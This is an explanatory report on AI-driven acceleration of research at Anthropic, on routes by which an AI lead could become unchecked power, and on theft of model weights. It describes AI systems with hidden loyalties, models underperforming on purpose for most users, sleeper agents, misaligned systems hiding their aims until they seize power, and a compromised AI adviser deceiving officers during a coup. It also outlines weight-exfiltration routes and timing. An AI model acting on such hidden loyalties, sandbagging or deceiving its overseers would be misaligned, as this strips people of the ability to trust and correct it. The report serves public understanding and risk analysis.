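In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa has tried to estimate the true gain. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, but his calculation shows how eight times as much code could mean a much smaller gain in productivity.

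Kwa (2026) starts with a researcher who spends half the working day on code before AI arrives, and assumes that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, research output is

*Y* = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that went into coding. If code rises by a factor *M* and other work stays the same, output rises by *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, that is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. So eight times the code makes a researcher a little less than three times as productive.

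This model assumes that code can replace other research work to a moderate degree, but the estimated gain barely changes if code is a poor or an excellent replacement. If it were a poor one, researchers would shift time from coding to other work, so an eightfold rise in code would mean that each hour of coding had become about 23 times as productive. The overall gain would be 2.75. If code were an excellent replacement, researchers would code nearly all day, and a speed-up of only 4.2 times per hour would explain the same rise in code. The gain would then be 3.07. The estimate is this stable by mathematical accident, because the effect of substitution nearly cancels out when *M* is close to *e*², or about 7.4.

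The estimate is more sensitive to how valuable the extra code is. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for that lowers the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the uncertainty was wide. Adjusting for that lowers the gain to about 2. Researchers also use AI to write code they would not have written by hand, such as a web page for monitoring their experiments, and this may add little to the research. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5, though AI help outside coding could raise it.

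Research needs compute as well as labour, so making a company's researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up its progress by less than 2.5 times. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research equals labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. Multiplying labour by 2.83 therefore multiplies the speed of research by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8. To double the pace through labour alone, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive.

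The same formula gives a reason to stay cautious even when AI labour alone less than doubles the pace of research, because more compute also speeds research up. If a company's compute grew eightfold over two years while AI made its researchers 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times faster, with only a factor of two coming from AI labour.

Another approach is to ask the researchers. The fourfold gain that Anthropic reported is the median answer from 130 employees in March 2026, and the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain, taken literally, means Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all AI assistance but its technical staff did everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely.

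We have good reason to distrust such answers. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. The tools have improved greatly since then, and Anthropic's staff know them well, so that result can't be assumed to hold in 2026. But METR can no longer easily repeat the trial, because too many developers refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) also criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report as weak evidence about the level of risk, because of the survey's small sample and framing.

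### How much faster progress has become

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its work rose during 2026. In April, the company said the effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace, with the gains concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had also become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests had stopped showing improvements.

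The private version of the August report came closer to a factor of two, with a central estimate just below it, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but found it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

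The fullest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

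The main public evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, so part of the acceleration would not be visible from public releases alone.

The interval covers uncertainty about each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, so the result is less certain than the interval suggests. Brinsa reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which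 would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The first explanation would considerably weaken the case for a doubling.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI had earlier found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, but one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

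If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. Anthropic could therefore have been right, but only narrowly, that AI had not yet doubled its pace. The speed-up would be somewhat larger if measured against research with no AI at all, because METR's baseline was a period in which researchers already used some AI.

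The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff felt a far bigger difference, with users of the most capable internal model rating themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very loose evidence because it came from informal emoji polls. In Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold gain in labour would make research almost four times as fast, about double METR's estimate of the pace from all causes. Either the staff overrate their gains or labour matters less than the formula assumes.

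METR also looked for bottlenecks that might soon stop the acceleration and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months. Their absence would count against some of the limits on the feedback loop, but METR's view changed several times as new information arrived, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Most of the acceleration so far comes from AI helping people rather than working alone. One researcher explained that colleagues used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and now try far more of them.

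Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the confidential details could show other developers how to accelerate, and promised that the company would report its own analysis in the coming weeks. His argument is reasonable if speed is the danger, but removing the evidence also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage, as he acknowledged. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and no comparable outside study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind has appeared.

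### What companies could publish

In March 2026, before most of these figures existed, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 indicators to track the effects of automation as well as its extent (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*). A central concern is what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much human understanding and control the research needs and how much it gets.

| Indicator | What it tracks | Public record by November 2026 |
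|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | AI performance on tasks such as replicating papers | Companies publish results routinely |
| Comparison trials | AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | A few studies |
| Oversight drills | How often a company's checks catch an AI told to sabotage research | Some experiments, little on real company systems |
| Misalignment tests | Tendencies such as sabotage or cheating on a task | Companies publish results with new models |
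| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Outside estimates; METR saw Anthropic's data privately |
| Staff surveys | Self-reported AI use and gains in productivity | Some results from Anthropic |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's role in setting research agendas, training and release | No known figures |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, oversight and other work | No known figures |
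| Defect reviews | Share of AI-made work with faults, by level of oversight | One partial result from Anthropic |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of AI attempts to undermine research | Accounts of single incidents, no regular count |
| Research staff | Headcount, seniority and spread of performance | METR saw Anthropic's headcount privately |
| Use of compute | How a company divides its chips among research activities | Outside estimates |
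| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | No known company figures |
| Permission lists | What AI may do with or without human approval | No known lists |

Companies mostly publish test results, which can double as advertising. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect firms to share strong results voluntarily and to omit or select among weak ones. Headcount, use of compute and capital share could show whether a company is replacing research labour with AI. These measures are relatively straightforward to track but largely not public. Each can mislead by itself. For example, capital share also rises when a company simply buys more chips. The proposal therefore relies on combinations of measures. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while faults in its work became more common, that would be more worrying than either trend alone.

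Data on how researchers spend their time would be especially useful. In the cases above, Kwa's model predicts that they spend between 17 and 95 percent of it on coding, depending on how well code can replace other research, so a simple time log could rule out some versions of the model. A log would also show whether researchers use the time AI saves to check its work or to produce more of it.

Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown, and it now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. The reviewer is a useful extra check, but the published result does not show how many faults now get past both Claude and the people supervising it.

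The headline figures also don't separate safety research from work on capabilities. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest comparing the two through benchmarks and staff surveys. Their reason is that safety research may be harder to accelerate, since its results are harder to measure, especially if an AI system hides its misbehaviour. METR's twofold estimate concerns capabilities on well-specified tasks. If safety research has sped up less, faster capabilities work leaves people less time to find out whether the next model is safe.

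## How a lead in AI could become unchecked power

Even if safety research kept pace and every AI system did exactly what its operators wanted, a large enough lead could free those operators from the checks that normally limit them. Companies often gain and lose technical leads, though, without threatening anyone's freedom.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, calls a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. AI must allow one actor or a small group to gain power, they must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement must sustain itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This is rarer than monopoly or strongman rule, and a company that only earns enormous profits from AI doesn't qualify. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes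 an even more drastic outcome, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future.

A coup in one country could fall short of both definitions and still be a catastrophe for the people who live there. It is presumably also more likely than lasting control over most of humanity, which would require such a coup, or something equivalent, and much more. Estimates of the danger depend heavily on which outcome a person has in mind.

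### Why rulers need other people

A dictator needs people to guard the palace, collect taxes and arrest the opposition, and any of them may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. More than 200 coups succeeded around the world between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts were rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a plotter has trouble finding recruits, and each recruit has good reason to think the plot will fail.

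Company leaders face a milder version of the same limit, because they depend on boards, senior managers and staff. Big projects have always needed many workers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. 80,000 Hours points out that anyone who needs so many workers has to convince them that the work is at least acceptable.

AI could remove the need for all these people, since a leader could use millions of AI workers instead. Forethought is describing systems well beyond today's, which would outperform top experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and could run robots that replace soldiers. Automated research could produce these abilities sooner and at about the same time as each other, and give them to whoever controls the research. After a coup, citizens could no longer bring the country to a halt by going on strike,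 and the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped.

Whether replacing people with machines makes a coup easier depends on whom the machines obey and who gets to use the best of them. An army of machines that refused every illegal order would be a better safeguard than soldiers, because a plotter can bribe or frighten soldiers.

### Loyalty and access

Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI workforces openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people's exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup.

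Open loyalty could arise without any plot, because most leaders prefer subordinates who follow instructions. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers object that these would hurt productivity. The system would carry out orders that are unethical but legal, such as building a hidden loyalty into the next model. In another scenario, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robot soldiers that must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict.

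To prevent a coup, a fully autonomous weapon would sometimes have to refuse a commander who insisted that an order was legal. This is difficult because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal, and a machine may know too little to judge. Military AI has so far followed instructions, while its human operators have been responsible for keeping within the law. Many people would hesitate to give a weapon that much discretion, and a weapon that disobeys its commander is also what people worried about loss of control fear.

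A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mentions a crude precedent. For a time, Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly had instructions to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer seems to have confirmed this. Those instructions were text given to the model before each request, so xAI could remove them by deleting a line. A loyalty trained into the model's weights would be much harder to find.

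In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would still be very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model. The training would take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would notice, and the resulting deception would be basic and easy to discover. With automated research, a chief executive could have AI systems do all the work, leaving no colleagues to notice it. The compromised model could then build the same loyalty into its successor, and so on, until a ministry or an army was using one of its descendants. Any tests the army ran when buying the system would come several model generations after the original tampering.

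Secret loyalties are the most speculative of the three risk factors. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, but this does not show that a loyalty would pass intact through several generations of models. Detection methods will also improve. Forethought replies that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or may not see enough of the model's internals and training data. This is a good reason to worry when auditors are far behind the company or have poor access, but a weak reason to think that secret loyalties are undetectable in principle.

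Access to the most capable AI can narrow because fewer projects remain at the frontier or because fewer people control each one. Rising costs may force companies to drop out, and the first company to automate its research may pull far ahead of the rest. A government may also merge the companies into one national project to keep the technology away from terrorists and rival states. A project that is ahead could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging them.

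Many employees in an AI project can currently use the best models, often with few safeguards, because their work requires it. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reason to restrict access. Forethought expects that executives could exempt themselves by citing productivity, and senior officials by citing national security. Executives also influence who gets compute, and could give their own projects more of it. Once AI does the research, a company may see no need to give human researchers access at all.

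Power can be concentrated within AI projects without being concentrated among them, and the reverse is also possible. Five equally strong companies, each with an automated staff that answers to one executive, would make a competitive market with almost no internal checks. A single national project could have thousands of employees and several oversight committees. Competition law can help keep several companies in the market, but it doesn't give employees back a say in what their company does.

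A model secretly loyal to one person could also give that person exclusive access to its full abilities by doing mediocre work for everyone else. This could happen even if the whole government used the same model.

### From automated research to a seizure of power

One path to a coup starts with a company's ordinary business decision to give more and more of its research to AI because AI is cheaper and faster. The remaining researchers supervise work they no longer do, and their influence shrinks even if they keep their jobs.

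If AI systems take over research work, fewer people can object to misconduct or report it. When hundreds of people help to build a model, a leader who wants something improper has to get it past some of them, and anyone who leaves can tell outsiders. An AI system would report it only if somebody had designed it to do so.

The newest model then stays inside the company. Stix and colleagues distinguish between access for the whole company, for selected teams and for the leadership alone. They add that other AI systems might become the only users. Tighter access can reduce the risk that employees misuse the model, but it also means fewer people know what the model can do and how the company uses it.

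Outsiders might notice nothing unusual. People who monitor AI progress often track chip purchases and compute use, but better software doesn't show up in either. In an example from Stix and colleagues, the efficiency of a company's algorithms normally triples each year, but automated research makes it grow ninefold instead. The company would then make a normal year of progress in half a year, since 9^(1/2) = 3. METR estimated the same doubling of pace for Anthropic, although it measured the capabilities of models rather than the efficiency of algorithms. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. At twice the pace, the same delay would hide a year of progress at the old rate.

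It is uncertain whether companies will hold models back for long. The examples in the Apollo report date from 2022 to 2024, and Erdil's objection that hiding the best model is expensive still partly holds. But Stix and colleagues think companies may come to fear that releasing their models would help competitors. A company could also keep its newest model secret and pay for it by selling older ones.

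With a model that nobody else can match, a few people could find security holes in many computer systems at once, search the law for loopholes or tailor a lobbying campaign to each legislator. They may start with innocent uses. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers who slowly drift from company business to personal aims. Misusing such a model might not require the help of subordinates or leave a paper trail, as corporate misconduct usually does.

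To take over a country, the group would still have to turn its advantage into control. In one of Forethought's scenarios, which requires no robot soldiers, most army officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than the alternatives. The conspirators hack it, and every copy tells its user that the coup has broad support in the armed forces and has already succeeded. Coups often work by seeming inevitable, so officers who would have resisted stay in their barracks. The conspirators in this scenario are military officials, but the head of the company that makes the adviser could do the same if it were secretly loyal to him.

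This path has roughly five steps: automated research, sidelined staff, a secret model, a decisive advantage and a successful seizure of power. Because their probabilities multiply, like *a*, *b* and *c* above, the whole path can be improbable even if no step seems far-fetched. Other paths would add to the total risk.

### The state as check and as usurper

Governments can use courts, regulators and armies to restrain a company that becomes too powerful, but these powers also put a head of state in a better position than any company executive to misuse AI. For example, a president who is commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to ask that military systems obey presidential orders. Forethought names heads of state and military officials, along with the leaders of AI projects, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

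In one scenario, a government merges AI development into a single project for national security. Only a few officials, including the president, are allowed to use the project's best hacking abilities. The army replaces many of its soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks the army's robots, disables some of them and uses the rest to impose martial law.

A leader could also dismantle the checks on his power gradually, without using force. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce every minor rule against opponents, overlook the offences of friends and watch far more people. Obedient AI could also replace civil servants who might refuse an order or report it. Forethought considers this especially worrying in bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

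Measures meant to stop one group from seizing power can make it easier for another. For example, 80,000 Hours says that government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for the officials in charge of the oversight.

Stead and Hobbs call the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" for how risks of concentrated power will appear in future. People's views of a clash between an AI developer and a defence ministry depend largely on which they trust less. Those who mainly fear that the state will seize power will see a company that can refuse the military as a useful check, while those who mainly fear the company will see unelected executives deciding what an elected government may do. Both concerns can be justified at once. Good intentions on either side would not resolve them, because the next executive or minister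 may have worse ones. A company's refusal and a government's demand are both easier to defend if their terms are public and a court can review them.

### A slower path

Power could also become concentrated without a coup or a secret model. Governments currently have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if automation made most people economically irrelevant and AI companies supplied the vast majority of government revenue.

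Governments that live on revenue from natural resources rather than on taxes from their citizens tend to become less accountable, a pattern political scientists call the resource curse. Forethought suggests that income from AI could have the same effect. Citizens also have leverage because they buy things, serve in armies and help run the government, but Stead and Hobbs warn that automation could undermine this too.

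Elections might continue but matter less. If AI changed the world very quickly, a government elected every few years might always be responding to a situation that had passed. Trade unions would also lose influence over companies that employ few people. Citizens might become much richer and still have no real say in how their country was run.

This path does not depend on an intelligence explosion, so much of its risk falls under *d* in the earlier formula, the probability of catastrophe when research is automated and no explosion follows. But it requires AI to take over most human work, and nobody knows how long that would take. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all human tasks by 2047, but did not give the same odds to the automation of all human occupations until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two estimates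 are hard to reconcile, and neither is a reliable guide.

The comparison with natural resources is also imperfect, because voters in an established democracy might have years to demand a share of the new income and legal protection for it. They would have much less chance if automation came quickly or a leader had already weakened the elections. Forethought also expects citizens whom the government no longer needs to be less able to resist a coup, so the slow path could make a sudden one easier.

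### What might keep power spread out

The feedback loop between AI and AI research may be weak. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that competitors could then catch up and no developer would keep a large lead. Current estimates of the returns to research don't rule this out. A weak loop would greatly reduce the danger of one developer having exclusive access to the most capable AI. However, a leader could still misuse obedient AI in the army or the civil service, even if several companies sold equally good systems.

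New abilities also spread, partly because some developers publish the weights of their models. If these open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, a leader would have little time to turn an advantage into power, at least at the pace of recent years. But if the leader's research sped up, those four months would contain more progress: eight months' worth at twice the old pace, and 40 months' worth at ten times. A short lag therefore gives good protection against a modest acceleration but not against an intelligence explosion.

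Comparisons with released models miss whatever a company keeps to itself. A copy of a model also doesn't come with the chips needed to run it millions of times. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute. However, people who want to restrain a government or a company don't always need AI as good as theirs. A newspaper or an opposition party with a slightly older model might still be able to uncover what the government or company was doing.

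Another objection is that software cannot occupy a parliament, and whoever controls it must still overcome people with guns. Forethought has several replies. A usurper could hack autonomous weapons the army already owned, and if one developer's AI had designed most of them, a few shared flaws might be enough to compromise the majority. A company with a near-monopoly on AI could build a huge robot industry and switch it to making weapons. The force might not have to be large, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

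These replies only partly answer the objection that controlling software is not the same as controlling military force. Hacking would provide an army only after the state had deployed many autonomous weapons. A huge robot industry would be hard to hide, and a government could intervene before the industry produced any weapons. The small coups of the past succeeded because other soldiers chose not to fight, but soldiers might fight if a businessman's drones surrounded the capital. The objection is much weaker when the person seizing power is a head of state, who already commands an army.

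The law forbids coups, and some AI laws may also cover models that never leave the company. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 laws and bills in the United States and the European Union and found that most could be interpreted to treat a company's internal use of AI as deployment. The EU's AI Act, for instance, refers to supplying a system "for own use". But the duties these laws impose may have little to do with concentrated power. One Washington State bill meant to prevent discrimination could have covered an internal tool that assigned tasks to a developer's engineers. Regulators also cannot inspect a model if they don't know it exists.

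Rival companies can offer governments an alternative supplier, and their AI systems can monitor one another in critical settings. These checks work while the companies have similar capabilities, but fail if one pulls far ahead or a government merges them. Most people who have power today would lose it if a small group took over, so they have strong reason to resist. 80,000 Hours sees this as grounds for hope, provided those people can tell what is going on. Secrecy about internal models makes that harder.

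Someone who stages a coup with misaligned AI systems may lose power to them, and 80,000 Hours thinks this risk could discourage attempts. But it can deter only people who suspect that their AI is misaligned. A system that hid its aims well would seem loyal, and Forethought warns that a coup with such systems might succeed for a while, until they seized power for themselves.

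## How model weights could be stolen and what a thief would gain

Exclusive access to a powerful model ends when someone else gets a copy. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not find out for a long time.

### Why the weights are worth stealing

Training a leading model takes huge computing facilities, specialist staff and billions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights gets much of the model's ability without paying to develop it, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of a Financial Times report.

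A thief would also get the model without many of its safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and they also use classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The classifiers run on the developer's servers and aren't part of the weights. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report. Fable 5, the public version, has broader classifiers, while only invited organisations can use Mythos 5. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5. The stolen model would still refuse some requests because of its training, but the thief could train it further until it stopped refusing.

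Some developers treat theft as more than a commercial problem. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Anthropic's Jason Clinton said the company worried much more about powerful technology reaching malicious or irresponsible people than about its intellectual property.

### Attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), provides the usual standard for protecting weights. It lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, from simple tricks played on employees to a military takeover. It also describes five classes of attacker, from amateurs with small budgets to states with vast resources, and judges how likely each class is to succeed with each attack.

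In one of these attacks, the thief finds and exploits an existing flaw in the software that a developer uses for machine learning. RAND estimated that an amateur would have a less than 20 percent chance of success, while the most capable states would have a more than 80 percent chance. A company that calls its weights secure therefore needs to specify which kinds of attackers it means.

A state's chance of stealing the weights also depends on how many routes lead to them and how many barriers stand on each route. If it had an 80 percent chance of success on each of two independent routes, it would fail on both only 4 percent of the time. But if it had to get past three independent barriers on a single route, with an 80 percent chance at each, it would succeed only about half the time. RAND recommends several layers of defence for this reason, although real barriers are rarely independent,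 since one stolen password may open several.

RAND's five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker. SL1 is basic, off-the-shelf security, which stops only amateurs. SL2 is meant to stop more professional hackers. SL3 aims to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, according to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop state attackers, with SL5 aimed at the most capable. SL5 requires advanced isolation from outside networks and some measures that nobody can yet put into practice.

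In 2024 RAND also named steps that developers could take within a year, and found none of them in wide use. Developers could keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer employees access to them, pay outsiders to attempt a theft, and set up programmes to detect disloyal insiders. They could also use confidential computing, which keeps data protected even while a chip is working on it.

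### Why developers limit outgoing traffic

The sheer size of the weights helps the defenders. A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits (10^8 bits) a second, a one-terabyte model takes

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^8 = 80,000 seconds

to leave the building, or about 22 hours. A theft that began on Friday evening would be over before the staff came back on Monday. If the company limits the connection to 1 megabit a second, the same file takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, which gives the security team three months to notice.

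In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" and listed limits on outgoing traffic first among ten notable security controls. A thief could shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality. At a quarter of the size, the transfer would take about 23 days instead of 93.

A company that sells its model's answers can't easily set a strict limit on outgoing data. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's hardware could generate 10^13 tokens a day, which would come to 40 terabytes if all of them left as plain text at roughly four bytes each. A one-terabyte model would add only 2.5 percent to that day's traffic. The company therefore has to set limits for individual machines or parts of its network, and the machines that answer customers must hold the weights. It can set much tighter limits for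 a model that only its own staff use.

Traffic limits can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device, so Anthropic also plans for physical break-ins, attacks through employees' devices, suppliers and cloud systems, and intruders who use one account to gain the permissions of another. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. Privileged cloud accounts require reauthentication every hour, and the system rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations even if the password is correct.

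### Where the companies stand

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of safeguards called ASL-3, which it said protected the weights against non-state attackers. It acknowledged in the February 2026 report that ASL-3 doesn't cover states that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources and the ability to develop new kinds of attack, or "sophisticated insiders".

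That last exception is wider than it sounds, because Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. These are the people best placed to copy the weights. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it would be enough to stop them.

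The companies that host a model might also be able to steal its weights. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three offer Claude through their clouds, so Anthropic would have to protect its weights from companies whose machines run them.

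By August 2026 Anthropic was saying that no frontier developer, itself included, could withstand sophisticated insiders or states using attacks built on previously unknown flaws. The company again listed ten controls, but according to ai.rud.is, it removed caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well more than half of the controls work, though withholding the caveats may be good security.

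On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a summary published by Daily Sabah, attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter and said it could not verify the rating. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has studied how well the two companies protect themselves, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

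The word of two unnamed people would be weak evidence for the rating on its own, but the rating fits what Anthropic had already conceded. SL3 should stop insiders, and Anthropic does not promise to stop the most dangerous ones, so "just below SL3" is about what one would expect. There is less evidence about OpenAI. According to Newsit, it replied that security was one of its main priorities and that it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI. That could be true at any of RAND's levels.

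Every developer policy compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* included a commitment to protect the weights of more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched "moonshot" projects as part of its plan for automated research. These projects aimed for unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic intended to complete significant projects of this kind by the time its models reached the threshold for automated research, according to a passage quoted by thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

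If METR was right that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed that threshold, this work may already be late. Anthropic is not obliged to hold its models back until the work is done. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* quotes the company as saying that the security goals in its roadmap are "no hard commitments", although Anthropic also says that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

Anthropic expects protecting model weights from theft to get harder. It keeps adding compute from providers whose security varies, and attackers may benefit from better AI faster than defenders do. Customer checks and other measures also make a model harder to misuse through the normal service, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

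### What stronger protection would cost

Moving beyond SL3 would affect researchers' daily work. Rosen said the companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access, and that this could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

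Nobody has published a good estimate of how much strict security slows research. On an isolated network, someone has to inspect every dataset and piece of outside software before it comes in. Researchers who lose access to the weights can't run experiments on them without going through a colleague. If a company automates its research, strict limits on access to the weights would also slow its AI agents, many of which need the same access as a trusted employee.

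Faster research also means that a developer loses more progress during each delay. If it works at twice the old pace, a three-month pause to rebuild its data centres loses as much progress as it used to make in six months. The pause would protect against a theft that might never happen, and the developer would lose ground to any competitors that carried on.

The most demanding measures take longer than three months. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, points out that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. A developer that waits until a model is clearly dangerous will have started too late. Arnold would treat AI laboratories as strategic national assets. Rosen's narrower proposal is for the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the companies.

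A company could save some of the cost by isolating only its strongest internal model and leaving the rest of its research on ordinary systems. But that model may be doing most of the research. Isolation would also add to the secrecy that could help a company's leaders misuse the model.

### What has been stolen so far

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of the weights of a leading closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the best-known leak, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online in 2023, after Meta had begun sharing its weights with researchers. The Financial Times did not report a theft either, and newmoney's *Financial Times* stresses that the SL3 rating is a judgment of how well the companies could resist one.

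Several known incidents fell short of theft. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took any weights. The contractors could use the model only through Anthropic's machines, so they lost access when the company cancelled the key. With a copy of the weights, they could have kept using it.

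Thefts of trade secrets are easier to find than thefts of model weights. Attacksurfaceai recounts that a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about its technology. Ferra.ru's *Google и др. раскритиковали за слабую защиту ИИ*, published in 2024, mentions the Google engineer Linwei Ding, who was accused of taking confidential AI chip designs for a Chinese start-up. Secrets like these can help a rival build its own models or chips, but they don't give it a finished model.

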